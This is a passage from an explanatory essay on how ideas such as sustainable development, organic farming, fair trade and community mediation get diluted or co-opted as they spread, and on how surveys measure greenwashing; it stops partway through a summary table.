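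The business ethicist Joseph DesJardins is most concerned about the dropping of the word "development" from "sustainable development." Sustainable development is a moral aim because the development is supposed to meet people's needs, but "sustainable" alone can mean merely "able to continue." DesJardins (2016) points out in *Is it Time to Jump off the Sustainability Bandwagon?* that one could talk about the sustainability of a Ponzi scheme in that sense.

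He argues that once "sustainability" became a noun of its own, some people used it to mean managing risks to long-term profit, which is too low a standard for business. A firm that harms the environment can manage risk by changing its products or by lobbying against new laws, and lobbying may be cheaper. Others expected too much of business by using the word to cover all of corporate responsibility. A society of human resource managers, for example, included nap rooms and on-site massages in its account of a sustainable workplace.

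The complaint about massages matters because the parts people add to an idea give an adopter more ways to score well without touching the original demand. Most of these additions are harmless, and some are good in themselves. By one count that DesJardins cites, 95 per cent of the world's 250 largest companies publish sustainability reports. The idea has spread very widely among these companies, but the count shows almost nothing about which parts of it they have taken up or whether they act on them.

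### The case for keeping it vague

In 2015, two American scholars of environmental law defended sustainable development, arguing that its critics were attacking popular versions of the concept and had overlooked its history. In their view, its core is a way of making decisions. Governments and companies should consider environmental and development goals together, on the same agenda and in the same institutions, instead of approving a project first and dealing with the damage later. Under its supporting principles, they should also take precautions under uncertainty, make polluters pay, and give the public information and a say.

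A term with that history can't mean just anything. Clearing a rainforest and impoverishing the people who live there isn't sustainable development on any reasonable reading. The defenders also see the lack of a single environmental target as a strength, since a fishery and a city need different targets, and specialists can work out the details. They compare the term to "wetland", which appeared in American usage in 1907 as a polite substitute for "swamp" and later became the basis of an elaborate system of legal protection.

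This reply is effective against the claim that the term is meaningless, but weaker against Redclift. Most disputes are about dams, mines and housing estates on which reasonable people disagree, and ruling out the worst cases does not settle them. Considering environmental effects doesn't guarantee a better decision either. The defenders themselves note that under American law an agency can fully consider the harm a project will do and then build it. They also accept that the term's historical meaning has often become obscure to younger people, many of whom take "sustainable" to mean vaguely green.

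Another defence of the term doesn't depend on its having a precise core. The political theorist James Meadowcroft, whom Paton quotes, regards sustainable development as a "bridging" concept that can unite "very different interests behind a common agenda". Developing countries would have refused if the commission had demanded an end to growth, and campaigners would have refused if it had ignored the environment. A vague term at least allowed them to meet and negotiate.

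Wider participation makes up for vagueness only if each country still does enough. Suppose that 170 similar countries would sign a vague agreement but only 60 would sign a precise one. The vague agreement would achieve more only if each of its members did more than about 35 per cent (60/170) of what a member of the precise one would do.

The effort can also grow if the signatories keep meeting. The climate treaty opened for signature at Rio aimed to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate but didn't specify how much warming was dangerous. The parties later translated that aim into limits of 2°C or 1.5°C. In 2002, members of the biodiversity treaty promised a significant reduction in the rate of biodiversity loss by 2010. They missed the target and replaced it with 20 more precise ones. A vague agreement can lead to a precise one, but governments may still fail to comply.

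### What the Sustainable Development Goals changed

In 2015 the UN adopted 17 Sustainable Development Goals with 169 targets, most of them for 2030. The goals are a fair test of the complaint about vagueness, because they replaced one vague sentence with a long list of things to measure. Nearly 40 per cent of the original indicators lacked an internationally agreed method, but every indicator now has one, according to the UN's *The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026* (2026).

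The best evidence on whether the goals changed politics comes from a 2022 review by 61 scholars, who assessed more than 3,000 studies published between 2016 and April 2021. They looked for discursive effects (changes in how people talk), normative effects (changes in laws and policies) and institutional effects (new or reorganised bodies and programmes). They used "transformative" only for cases where all three occur throughout a political system.

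They found that the goals had mostly changed how governments talked. Some governments had set up coordinating bodies, and 176 countries had presented voluntary reviews of their progress at the UN. But there was little evidence that governments had moved substantial money towards the goals or passed more demanding laws because of them. Governments tended to pick the goals that fitted what they already planned to do. Paraguay had adopted its national plan for 2030 a year before the goals existed, and never merged the two. Countries also generally favoured the social and economic goals over the environmental ones.

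The goals had real benefits. Campaigners used them to hold governments to account, and cities were often more ambitious than national governments. But the reviewers note that many of the studies assumed the goals had caused any change in line with them after 2015. That assumption exaggerates the goals' influence, so finding only small effects despite it is stronger evidence that the goals changed little. However, the review covers only about the first third of the period to 2030, relies mainly on work in English and cannot reflect the effects of the pandemic.

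Widespread adoption of the language with little change in policy or spending looks a lot like decoupling. But vague wording cannot fully explain it, because the goals are far more specific than the 1987 definition. They are also voluntary, so a government can follow a precise target on phone access and ignore an equally precise one on fisheries. That supports Victor's complaint about missing priorities better than the complaint that nobody knows what the term means.

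The UN's figures on the state of the world are better than the review might suggest, though still poor. Of the 169 targets, 139 have enough data to show a trend:

| Progress since 2015 | Share of the 139 targets | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| On track or met | 15% | 21 |
| Moderate | 21% | 29 |
| Marginal | 32% | 44 |
| Stagnant | 17% | 24 |
| Worse than in 2015 | 15% | 21 |

The figures had changed little from the year before. Xinhua's *UN report shows insufficient progress on SDGs* (2025) gave 35 per cent as on track, nearly half as stalling and 18 per cent as in reverse. The 35 per cent presumably includes moderate progress, as the comparable 36 per cent for 2026 does. If so, the news report left out that qualification, and the share on track without moderate progress was less than half of 35 per cent.

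These figures do not show how much of the change was due to the goals. Internet access rose from 40 to 74 per cent of the world's population, for instance, but would surely have risen a good deal without a UN target. Victor made the same point in 2006 about phones and computers under the earlier Millennium Development Goals. Failure to meet the goals does not prove that the idea is empty either, since foreign aid fell by 23 per cent in 2025 and wars reversed years of development in some countries.

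The goals now also have open opponents. The UN Sustainable Development Solutions Network projects that countries will meet only 16 per cent of the targets by 2030. In its announcement, which appears in WAME's *Publication of the Sustainable Development Report 2026* (2026), the network says the United States has begun actively opposing sustainable development and the international institutions behind it. A government has little reason to reject a phrase that commits it to nothing, so the idea may have more content than its critics allow. However, the United States may object mainly to the institutions.

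### Counting definitions

Researchers have measured how much definitions vary for a related idea, the circular economy, which keeps materials in use by reducing, reusing and recycling instead of throwing things away. In 2017, the environmental social scientist Julian Kirchherr and his colleagues collected 114 definitions of the term and found 95 different ones. They worried that so much variation might eventually make the concept collapse.

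The concept remained in use, and by late 2021 one academic database held more than 13,000 documents that used the term, about 60 per cent of them from the previous two years. Kirchherr, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptualizing the Circular Economy (Revisited)*, repeated the exercise with later academic articles. They sampled 364 of 6,566 publications, drawing four-fifths of the sample from the most cited work, and ended with 221 definitions. Two coders checked each definition for 30 elements, and the ranges in the table reflect small differences between them.

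| Element | 2017 definitions | Later definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Recycling | 79% | 76–78% |
| Reducing use of resources | 54–55% | 49–52% |
| Environmental quality as an aim | 36% | 48–52% |
| Social equity as an aim | 19% | 24–27% |
| Sustainable development as an aim | 11% | 27–31% |
| Future generations | under 1% | 9–11% |

The figure of 221 definitions is easy to misread. It is the number of sampled articles that contained something the researchers could code, and a larger sample would have produced a higher number. Kirchherr and colleagues say that most of the definitions differ much more in wording than in substance. For example, one scholar writes "social justice" where another writes "social equity", and the coders counted both as the same element.

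The percentages show only what authors mentioned. An author who left out future generations may care about them but have lacked space, although the coders reduced this problem by also reading the text around each definition. The later sample contains only academic work, so it can't show what companies or ministries mean by the term, let alone whether they waste less material.

Scatter among definitions does not measure dilution either, because it can increase as more definitions adopt an idea. If a share *p* of definitions contain some element, the probability that two picked at random agree about it, by both including it or both leaving it out, is *p*² + (1 − *p*)². The share that included sustainable development as an aim rose from 11 per cent in the 2017 set to 29 per cent in the later one, so the probability of agreement fell from about 80 per cent to 59 per cent. The earlier definitions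 agreed almost perfectly about future generations, because 113 of the 114 left them out.

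## How official standards reshaped community mediation, organic food and fair trade

A government can praise the Sustainable Development Goals while ignoring them, because nobody checks its conduct first. Some movements, by contrast, have come under an official standard, meaning written rules on who may use a name or practise a method with official approval. A standard makes an idea much harder to stretch. But somebody has to choose which parts of the idea go into the rules, and inspectors have no reason to check for the rest.

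### Community mediation and the American courts

A mediator is a neutral person who helps the two sides of a dispute reach their own agreement but, unlike a judge, cannot impose one. In the late 1970s, American activists began opening neighbourhood centres where trained volunteers mediated quarrels over noise, small debts and barking dogs. According to *A Stage Model of Social Movement Co-optation* (Coy and Hedeen, 2005), the movement wanted an alternative to formal courts, which it regarded as expensive, slow and unresponsive to community needs. Its supporters also valued volunteering, social justice and local control over how people settle disputes.

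Coy and Hedeen divide the co-optation of the community mediation movement into four stages, each with several steps. The process starts when the movement points out an institution's failing, officials accept some of the criticism as useful, and the two sides begin to work together. American judges were willing to listen because minor cases were filling their calendars. In 1976 the Harvard law professor Frank Sander told a conference of judges and lawyers that courts should send each dispute to whatever process suited it, including mediation. The Justice Department soon paid for pilot mediation centres in Atlanta, Kansas City and Los Angeles.

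In the next stage, appropriation, the institution takes over the movement's language and techniques. Courts set up their own programmes, called them mediation, and used the same private meetings, neutral helpers and written agreements. A court can do all this without teaching a neighbourhood to handle its own conflicts.

During assimilation, the institution absorbs the movement's people and programmes. Experienced mediators take court jobs, and independent centres come to rely on courts for cases and money. Resolution Systems Institute's *How Courts and Community Mediation Work Together* treats referrals and funding separately, since some courts send cases to a centre without paying for them, so the centre does the court's work at its own expense.

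Finally, the institution changes the programme's goals and writes the new ones into rules. A centre that used to count the residents it had trained starts counting the cases it keeps out of court. Judges order people to try mediation, which the activists had thought of as voluntary, and states set qualifications for mediators. For years, Florida required mediators in larger civil cases to be experienced lawyers or retired judges, which excluded most neighbours who might have volunteered.

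A mediation centre can lose its independence from the courts without anyone acting in bad faith. San Francisco's Community Boards, which began in 1976, tried to stay independent of court referrals and had trouble finding enough disputes to mediate. A centre that accepts referrals has more work, but the court then decides which disputes to send.

Becker (1986), in *Conflict and Paradox in the New American Mediation Movement*, already saw mediation moving towards professional staff, bureaucracy and legal procedure, though some programmes were still pursuing social and political change. Harrington and Merry (1988), in *Ideological Production*, found that rival groups disagreed about what community justice meant but increasingly agreed on the mediation process. Courts needed only that process, so they could easily co-opt the part of the idea that the groups agreed on.

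The absorption of community mediation into the official system was far from complete. Kluwer Mediation Blog's *20 000 volunteer mediators* (2012) reported that 86 per cent of community mediation centres were non-profit organisations and 11 per cent were government bodies, with the rest mixed. Some 88 per cent handled disputes between neighbours, and 57 per cent offered restorative justice, in which offenders meet the people they harmed. These figures are weak evidence of local control, though, because a non-profit centre can still get most of its cases from judges.

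Coy and Hedeen based their model on community mediation, so its good fit there does not test it. Organic food is a better test, and the model fits it less neatly.

### How a whole farm became a list

Lord Northbourne, an English farmer, introduced the term "organic farming" in a 1940 book. He meant that a farm should work as a living whole, with crops, animals and soil sustaining one another and few supplies coming from outside. Avoiding synthetic fertiliser was only one consequence of that view. Many Americans who took up organic methods in the 1960s and 1970s also wanted small farms that sold locally.

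An inspector who visits once a year can check a farm's receipts for a forbidden fertiliser much more easily than judge whether the farm is a living whole. As organic food became a trade, certifiers wrote down what farmers could and could not use, and their rules differed. The US Department of Agriculture's draft rule, *National Organic Program* (2000), counted 49 state and private bodies with their own standards. The industry had tried and failed to agree on a voluntary national scheme in the late 1980s, and a trade association then asked Congress for a compulsory one.

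The organic case began differently from Coy and Hedeen's model. Judges had a use for mediators, but USDA had shown little interest in organic farmers. Earl Butz, agriculture secretary in the early 1970s, said that before the country went back to organic farming, somebody would have to decide which 50 million Americans should starve. The organic industry still asked the government to regulate the term "organic".

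In 1990 Congress passed the Organic Foods Production Act, whose stated purposes are to set national standards for marketing organic products, to assure consumers that the standards are consistent, and to make trade easier. None of these purposes mentions soil, so the change of goals that the stage model places last came with the first federal law.

*Harvey v. Veneman* (Schwarzer, 2005), a federal appeals ruling, explains how the Act works. Farmers and processors may use only the synthetic substances that a National List permits, and they must follow a plan agreed with an accredited certifier. A citizen board proposes what goes on the list. Of its 15 seats, four belong to farmers, three each to environmental and consumer representatives, two to processors, and one each to a retailer, a scientist and a certifier. The agriculture secretary appoints the members but may not approve a synthetic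 substance that the board has not proposed. This veto gives the board more than what Selznick called formal co-optation, a title without power, but it covers little besides substances.

A grower who replaces a banned fertiliser with an approved one can satisfy the list and otherwise farm much as before. USDA's rules still reflect the older idea by requiring crop rotation and practices that maintain the soil, but compliance with the list has taken priority when the two conflicted. Some greenhouse companies grow vegetables hydroponically, with the roots in liquid nutrients instead of soil, and some certifiers approve them because the nutrients comply with the list. The citizen board recommended excluding most soilless growing in 2010. USDA kept allowing it, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision in 2022.

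### The draft rule and 275,603 comments

USDA took seven years to publish a first draft of the rules for organic food. That draft, *National Organic Program* (1997), did not explicitly ban genetic engineering, irradiation or sewage sludge. Gilman, one of the critics at the time, also objected in *On Farming Organic* to antibiotics, confined livestock, chemical seed treatments and synthetic food ingredients.

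A memo in the files of President Clinton's Domestic Policy Council listed almost 200,000 comments, unfavourable editorials in the *New York Times* and other large newspapers, and worried letters signed by 47 House members and 31 senators. The main complaint was about the three technologies. Dan Glickman, the agriculture secretary, dropped them from the standard but said they were safe and had important roles in agriculture, Supermarket News reported. Eventually 275,603 people wrote in, the largest response to a proposed rule in USDA's history.

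The revised draft of March 2000 banned all three technologies. It also prohibited antibiotics for organic livestock and no longer permitted any substance that the citizen board had not recommended. The final rule, which took effect in October 2002, raised the minimum organic content for products labelled "made with organic" ingredients from the draft's 50 per cent to 70 per cent. A food labelled simply "organic" needed 95 per cent.

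Organic food departs furthest from the stage model here. After the government had taken over the word "organic," the public made it restore some of the word's original meaning. It helped that USDA had to publish its draft and respond to comments, that existing private standards showed what growers already meant by the word, and that the objection to sewage sludge was easy to explain.

But the reasons for the bans had changed. USDA wrote that no current scientific evidence showed an unacceptable risk from any of the three technologies, and that it was banning them because consumers did not expect them in organic food. This is reinterpretation, as in the World Bank's economic case for gender equality. If shoppers stopped objecting to genetically engineered wheat, USDA would lose its stated reason for the ban, but the ecological objections would remain.

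### Harvey's lawsuit and the reply from Congress

The new rules still allowed some synthetic ingredients in processed food. Arthur Harvey, who grew organic blueberries and worked as an organic inspector, sued USDA in 2002, arguing that nine parts of the rules diluted the Act. He took seven of his claims to the appeals court, which ruled for him on two in January 2005.

The judges held that the Act banned adding synthetic ingredients when processing organic food, and that USDA could not use the National List to get round the ban. The second issue was the feed given to dairy herds in the year before their milk could be sold as organic. USDA had let farmers use only 80 per cent organic feed for the first nine months. If a cow ate the same amount every month, 15 per cent of its feed for the year could be non-organic (20 per cent × 9/12).

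Harvey also gained from a claim he lost. One clause seemed to allow any non-organic crop that was "not commercially available in organic form", and USDA had once read it that way, but the judges limited it to five listed products, such as cornstarch and kelp.

The victory over synthetic ingredients lasted ten months, until Congress amended the Act in November 2005 to allow any synthetic ingredient on the National List. Congress made the change in an annual spending law, and Selya (2007) notes in *Harvey v. Johanns* that no legislative history accompanied it. Harvey returned to court with the narrower argument that Congress had permitted synthetic "ingredients", which labels must disclose, but not "processing aids", which leave at most traces in food and need not be disclosed. The judges rejected this argument as "too clever by half".

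The briefs listed in the two rulings show that organic groups supported both sides. In the 2005 case, Greenpeace, the Sierra Club, the Organic Consumers Association and a regional organic farming association supported Harvey. In the 2007 case, the Organic Trade Association, which represents organic businesses, supported USDA. Some of the pressure on the organic standard came from companies that already sold organic food, whereas the pressure on community mediation had come mostly from the courts.

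Non-organic ingredients, synthetic or not, could make up at most 5 per cent of the weight of a food labelled "organic", so the dispute over ingredients concerned only a small part of the product. The Act had never covered farm size, workers' wages or distance to market, so Harvey could not have sued over those.

### The conventionalization hypothesis

The strongest claims about what organic farming lost concern those omissions. In 1997 the American researchers Daniel Buck, Christina Getz and Julie Guthman published a study of the organic vegetable trade in northern California. They argued that agribusiness was moving into the most profitable crops and into distribution, bringing industrial methods with it, while smaller growers survived on labour-intensive crops and direct sales. Their argument became known as the conventionalization hypothesis. *Organic agriculture and the conventionalization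 hypothesis* (Best, 2008) summarizes it as the claim that organic farming is becoming "a slightly modified model of conventional agriculture".

Guthman later argued that land prices help drive the change. Suppose organic vegetables earn an extra $400 an acre each year. An investor content with a 5 per cent return could pay up to $8,000 more for that acre. A newcomer who buys or rents at the higher price needs the $400 just to cover the extra cost of the land, even if they don't care about profit, and can't easily leave a field in clover for a season to rebuild the soil.

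To test the hypothesis in Germany, Best surveyed 973 organic farmers in three western regions in spring 2004 and compared early and late adopters. Newer organic farms were on average more specialised and slightly larger, and a few very large, highly specialised farms had converted in recent years. A growing proportion of farmers did not hold pro-environmental attitudes, but the vast majority, including new organic farmers, still held them strongly. Best called this pattern "incipient conventionalization".

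Two years earlier, *Are the motives of recent adopters in line with the conventionalisation hypothesis?* (Best, 2006) had reached a rather different conclusion from the same survey by comparing new organic farmers with the 826 conventional farmers who replied. The new organic farmers cared less about high yields, market prices and easy weed control, and more about avoiding chemicals and receiving subsidies. Best concluded that their attitudes contradicted the hypothesis. Both conclusions can be right, because recent converts can be less green than the pioneers and still differ clearly from farmers who never converted.

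A single survey also can't show how farmers' commitment changed over time. Pioneers who lost interest may have given up organic farming before 2004, which would make the early group look more committed than it was when it started. Newcomers may become more committed over the years, as recruits do in Harrison and Carroll's simulation. Either effect would make the decline look larger than it was.

Results from elsewhere are mixed too. Ola Flaten and colleagues surveyed about 160 organic dairy farmers in Norway and reported in 2006 that later entrants fed their cows more concentrate and more often had financial reasons for converting. In 2001, Alan Hall and Veronika Mogyorody found only limited support for the hypothesis in Ontario.

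The case for conventionalization is stronger after the food leaves the farm, a stage that none of these surveys covers. A farmer can remain a convinced environmentalist while selling to a large food company. General Mills bought the company behind Cascadian Farm, an organic pioneer from Washington State, around the end of 1999, and the dairy company Dean Foods took over Horizon Organic in 2004.

### What the organic standard kept

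Much of the original idea of organic farming is still enforceable. Certified farmers cannot use genetically engineered seed, sewage sludge or most synthetic pesticides and fertilisers, and a certifier inspects them every year. USDA has also made some rules stricter. Since 2010 it has required organic cattle to graze for at least 120 days a year, and a 2023 rule requires proper outdoor space for hens. USDA had issued an earlier version of the hen rule in January 2017 but withdrew it in 2018.

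Organic sales and farmland have both grown greatly. *Harvey v. Veneman and the National Organic Program* (Fiser, 2007) puts American sales of organic food in 2005 at $13.8 billion, or 2.5 per cent of all food sales. In 2025 the Organic Trade Association put sales for 2024 at $71.6 billion, including some textiles and other non-food goods. The 2025 yearbook of the research institute FiBL and the federation IFOAM recorded 98.9 million hectares of organic land worldwide at the end of 2023, about nine times as much as in 1999.

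Organic farmland makes up 2.1 per cent of the world's farmland. More than half of the organic land is in Australia, mostly grazing land where farmers would use few chemicals anyway, so the total overstates the change in how people farm.

A large organic lettuce company keeps synthetic chemicals off more land with every field it converts, but it also competes with small mixed farms. Whether its growth is progress depends on whether the organic movement's main aim was to stop the use of those chemicals or to replace industrial farming with such farms. The organic standard measures progress only towards the first aim, which may be why the movement's businesses and its critics interpret the growth figures so differently.

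### Why fair trade split and organic food did not

Fair trade has a similar standard, but no law backs it. In 1988 a Dutch development organisation, working with coffee growers in southern Mexico, launched a label for coffee bought on better terms from farmers' cooperatives. Buyers paid at least a minimum price. Later they also paid a premium, and the cooperatives' members decided together how to spend it. Similar labels in other countries joined in 1997 to form the body now called Fairtrade International.

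*Corporate cooptation of organic and fair trade standards* (Jaffee and Howard, 2009) compares how companies took part in setting and renegotiating the rules of the two movements. The success of organic food and fair trade attracted large firms, but the rules threatened those firms' profits and usual ways of doing business. Such firms can gain a good deal by joining the movement and asking for easier rules.

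A company that wants a looser standard has to persuade whoever owns it. For organic food, that meant USDA, which takes public comments and can lose in court, or Congress. This route is slow, but a win such as the 2005 amendment applies nationwide at once, and opponents can't opt out. In fair trade, the company needed only to persuade a private certifier. Critics could protest the result, but unlike Harvey, they had no statute to sue under.

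The certifier in the United States, TransFair USA, also earned a fee on each pound of certified coffee. Suppose a small roaster buys 5 million pounds a year, all of it fair trade, and a chain buys 300 million pounds, of which 5 per cent is fair trade. The chain's 15 million certified pounds bring in three times as much in fees as the roaster's 5 million. If the certifier required every company to buy at least half its coffee on fair trade terms, the roaster would be unaffected, but the chain might leave, and the certifier would lose three-quarters of its income from the two companies. Organic certifiers also depend on fees, which may tempt them to inspect leniently, but they can't change the federal rules to keep a client.

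Fair Trade USA split from Fairtrade International over plantations. Fairtrade certification began with smallholder coffee, but by 2017 it covered 20 commodities, many of them produced by hired workers (Raynolds 2017). Fairtrade International certified large estates for products such as tea and bananas but certified coffee only from organised smallholders. In September 2011 Fair Trade USA, formerly TransFair, announced that it would leave the international body at the end of the year. It planned to certify coffee estates and small farmers who didn't belong to cooperatives.

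It argued that the cooperative rule shut out some of the poorest people in the coffee trade, who own no land and work for wages. There is decent evidence for this. In 2014, after several years of fieldwork in Ethiopia and Uganda, researchers at SOAS, University of London, reported that wage workers in areas with Fairtrade producer organisations were often paid less than those in comparable areas without them. Opponents replied that estates could easily supply big buyers and would undercut the cooperatives that the founders had created the label for. An estate worker may get a share of the premium, but does not own the farm or bargain over the price of the coffee.

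Whether this was co-optation depends on which demand counts as the main one. People who think fair trade was meant to give small farmers power in the market will say that Fair Trade USA kept the name but abandoned its purpose, while those who think it was meant to raise the incomes of poor people in the coffee trade can call the change an overdue extension. The evidence from Ethiopia and Uganda shows that the original rules had left many people out, but it doesn't show that certifying estates would help them.

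The organic movement had equally serious disputes, but nobody could set up a rival standard under the same name. The 1990 Act reserves the word "organic" for products that meet the federal rules. USDA also barred private certifiers from requiring more than those rules for use of their own seals, and Harvey lost his challenge to that restriction. Reserving the word protected shoppers from looser uses of it, but also kept stricter certifiers from competing under it. Nobody owns the phrase "fair trade", so both sides kept using it when the American certifier left.

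### Breakaway labels and exits

Jaffee and Howard, in *Who's The Fairest of Them All?*, study the competing fair trade labels facing American shoppers. Latin American and Caribbean producers within Fairtrade International created one of these labels, the Small Producer Symbol. Only organisations of small producers can use it for their goods, and its minimum price for coffee has been higher than Fairtrade's. It keeps much more of the founders' idea than Fair Trade USA does, but far fewer people have heard of it.

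Dissident organic farmers have had to add to the federal label instead of replacing it. The Real Organic Project, which began in 2018 after the fight over hydroponics, certifies farms that meet the federal standard and also grow in soil and keep their animals on pasture. More than 1,000 farms have joined. Regenerative Organic Certified, which the Rodale Institute, the clothing company Patagonia and the soap maker Dr. Bronner's launched at about the same time, adds rules on soil health, animal welfare and the treatment of workers. Together, these labels restore much of what the 1990 Act left out, for customers willing to learn what they mean. Other companies avoid the official mark. Eden Foods, an organic company in Michigan, said in 2006 that it would not use the USDA seal.

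Some big companies have left Fairtrade for the opposite reason, to run their own schemes. Cadbury began moving its chocolate from the Fairtrade mark to its own Cocoa Life programme in 2016, and the British supermarket Sainsbury's tried a "Fairly Traded" label on its tea the following year. Under Fairtrade, producers decide for themselves how to spend the premium, but Sainsbury's gave the final say to a board it had set up. The label's wording was so close to "Fairtrade" that many shoppers probably missed the difference.

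B Lab, an American non-profit founded in 2006, awards B Corp certification to whole companies that score well on their treatment of workers, communities and the environment. For years a company needed 80 points in total, and a high score in one area could make up for a low one in another. Nespresso, Nestlé's coffee capsule company, qualified in 2022, to the dismay of many smaller members. Dr. Bronner's had more than 200 points, but shoppers saw the same logo on both companies' products.

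In February 2025 Dr. Bronner's announced that it would drop its B Corp certification. It objected to sharing a logo with multinationals that had poor records on labour and the environment, and wanted B Lab to require credible certification of companies' main supply chains. In April B Lab published new standards that replaced the single total score with minimum requirements in each of seven areas. This addressed the problem of companies offsetting low scores in one area with high scores in another, but did not meet the demand about supply chains. Dr. Bronner's still left, and helped start an alternative called the Purpose Pledge.

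Members who leave because a label is too weak lose much of their influence over the next revision, and those who remain are on average more content with the current rules. Farmers in the Real Organic Project have avoided that problem by keeping their federal certification, so they can still press USDA as certified producers while selling under a stricter label.

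## How companies adopt environmental language without the practice

Certified labels such as the organic and fair trade marks account for only a small part of what companies tell shoppers about the environment. McGuinn, McNeill and colleagues (2020), in *Environmental claims in the EU*, checked web-shop pages and adverts in 15 EU countries. The EU's own voluntary labels appeared on 3 per cent of them, and claims outside the official schemes appeared on 31 per cent. Companies write many of these unofficial claims themselves, and nobody has to approve them first.

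### Why organisations separate what they say from what they do

Sociologists had an explanation for the gap between words and practice before anyone spoke of greenwashing. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations keep adding departments, policies and programmes that have little to do with their daily work because people share beliefs about what a proper organisation has, such as a personnel department or a research programme. An organisation that adopts these things gains legitimacy and resources, whether or not it gets better at its job. Pollution was one of their examples. As public concern about it grew, new professions and programmes appeared, and organisations adopted them.

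General rules often fit badly with particular work. An organisation that followed all of them strictly would disrupt what it does, and one that openly refused would lose support. Decoupling, in which the organisation adopts the policy but leaves its practice unchanged, avoids both problems. Meyer and Rowan list the usual signs: goals become vague, inspection becomes a formality and data on results disappear. A hospital, for example, counts the patients it treats and tries to ignore how many it cures. Accreditors, trustees and government agencies help to keep this going because they often accept an organisation's credentials at face value, which is less trouble than checking them.

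A clothing company might appoint a sustainability director and publish a policy on cotton, but still reward its buyers only for finding the lowest price. The director may be sincere. Meyer and Rowan didn't regard decoupled organisations as generally fraudulent. Decoupling is therefore a broader idea than greenwashing, in which environmental claims make a product or organisation look better than its practices justify.

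They expected decoupling mainly where outsiders find it hard to judge the output. Shoppers can see whether a detergent cleans a shirt, but not what its factory put into a river. They argued from theory and examples, many from schools and hospitals, so their claim needed testing on companies.

### When a false claim pays

Some greenwashing has a simpler cause, which is that lying can be profitable. Let *G* be what a company gains from a false claim, *p* the chance that somebody detects and punishes it, and *F* the penalty. On average the claim pays when

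*G* > *p* × *F*.

Suppose the gain is €1 million and the penalty is €5 million. At a 10 per cent chance of detection, the expected penalty is €500,000, so the company gains €500,000 on average. At 25 per cent, the expected penalty is €1.25 million, so it loses €250,000 on average. The break-even point is 20 per cent, and doubling the penalty would lower it to 10 per cent.

Under EU rules that took effect in September 2026, a company that makes a false environmental claim about a product could be fined 4 per cent of the product's revenue in the country concerned, according to *What to know about the EU's updated anti-greenwashing law* (Clancy, 2026). If the chance of detection is 25 per cent and the fine is the only penalty, a false claim pays when it raises profit by more than 1 per cent of that revenue. Authorities can also make the company withdraw the product or run adverts admitting what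 it did, and either could cost far more than the fine.

False claims hurt honest companies through the same arithmetic. Imagine that greener paint costs €3 a tin more to make and that shoppers would pay €4 extra if they were sure of getting it. If they believe every claim, an honest maker earns an extra €1 a tin and a dishonest one €4. Once shoppers learn that only half the claims are true, they will pay about €2 extra, so the honest maker loses €1 a tin while the dishonest one still gains €2. Making greener paint is profitable only while more than three-quarters of claims are true. Below that, honest makers stop producing it, the share of true claims falls further, and the extra price eventually disappears.

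The economist George Akerlof described this process in 1970, using the example of used cars. EU officials reasoned similarly when they proposed common rules for green claims. *Consumer protection*, a page from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), argues that companies making a genuine effort would win customers more easily and face less unfair competition.

The calculation assumes that companies know their claims are false. Many misleading claims probably come from marketing departments that use words like "natural" without thinking much about them. Bigger fines will do little to prevent those claims unless the departments also learn the rules.

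### How surveys have counted misleading claims

The best-known early figures come from TerraChoice, a Canadian firm that advised companies on green marketing. Its researchers went into shops, wrote down every environmental claim they found, and tested the claims against a list of "sins". There were six at first:

- **Hidden trade-off:** calling a product green because of one feature and ignoring other important effects
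- **No proof:** giving no evidence that a shopper can easily find
- **Vagueness:** using words such as "all-natural", which would also cover arsenic
- **Irrelevance:** boasting that a product has no CFCs when the law bans them anyway
- **Lesser of two evils:** selling, for example, organic cigarettes
- **Fibbing:** saying something false

TerraChoice later added false labels as the seventh of its "sins of greenwashing." These are images or words that suggest an endorsement nobody gave. Its researchers once bought a meaningless "certification" mark online for $15.

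TerraChoice's *Six Sins of Greenwashing* (2007) found few outright lies. Fibbing made up 1 per cent of the sins, while hidden trade-offs made up 57 per cent and missing proof 26 per cent. The largest survey, TerraChoice's *The Sins of Greenwashing* (2010), covered 12,061 claims about 5,296 home and family products in 34 American and Canadian shops. Over 95 per cent of the products had at least one sin. About 70 per cent had claims without proof, and 67 per cent had vague claims.

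That test was very strict. Even among products certified by one of the programmes TerraChoice rated most highly, only a little over 30 per cent were free of sin. TerraChoice itself told shoppers who suspected greenwashing to keep buying green products, because most greenwashing was exaggeration and the product was probably still the greener choice.

The trend is doubtful too. TerraChoice said in 2010 that the share of sin-free products had doubled in each of the last two years. But the previous edition, *The Seven Sins of Greenwashing*, found only 25 of 2,219 products (1.1 per cent) sin-free and called the change since 2007 statistically insignificant. The share later rose to 4.4 per cent, but in the same year TerraChoice changed how it defined and applied the hidden trade-off, whose frequency fell from 71 to 27 per cent. TerraChoice also belonged to UL, a large testing and certification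 company, and News & Review's *Behind the label* noted that TerraChoice could benefit if its findings led more manufacturers to seek certification.

McGuinn and colleagues produced the European figures that politicians quote most often, in a study for the European Commission. In the first of its two parts, which used quite different samples, evaluators looked at 1,305 randomly selected products in web shops and 1,616 adverts. About 80 per cent carried an environmental claim, counting pictures of trees and blue or green backgrounds, and 35 per cent carried an explicit one, in words or a logo. Evaluators judged whether each explicit claim seemed clear, unambiguous, accurate and verifiable. They found at least one that did not on 23 per cent of all the pages and adverts, or about two-thirds of those with an explicit claim.

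For the second part, national legal experts spent about a day on each of 150 claims. They counted a claim as misleading if it was unclear, inaccurate or not backed by adequate evidence. They judged 80 claims (53.3 per cent) misleading. They found 54 unclear, 47 inaccurate and 61 without adequate evidence, and 31 had all three faults. Twelve of the 80 were accurate and well supported but unclear. Different experts reached opposite conclusions about the clarity of very similar claims. One advert for organic beef failed because the packaging lacked the EU's organic logo.

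The researchers chose these 150 claims because they looked interesting, giving priority to ones the evaluators already suspected, and warned that the sample was meant for qualitative conclusions. The European Commission's public web page *Green claims* nevertheless gives 53 per cent as the share of all green claims that are vague, misleading or unfounded, and adds that 40 per cent have no supporting evidence. In most of the unsubstantiated cases, the experts had found some evidence but thought it incomplete or unpersuasive. Segal (2026), in *New EU Anti-Greenwashing Rules Enter into Force*, later called the 40 per cent "completely unsubstantiated". Qualifications also disappeared early in the retelling experiments.

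The European Commission's *Screening of websites for 'greenwashing'* (2021) provides a third European figure. Consumer authorities searched company websites and examined 344 claims that already seemed dubious. They had reason to think 42 per cent of these were false or deceptive.

| Survey | What the researchers examined | What counted as misleading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerraChoice, 2010 | 5,296 products with green claims | Any of seven sins | Over 95% of products |
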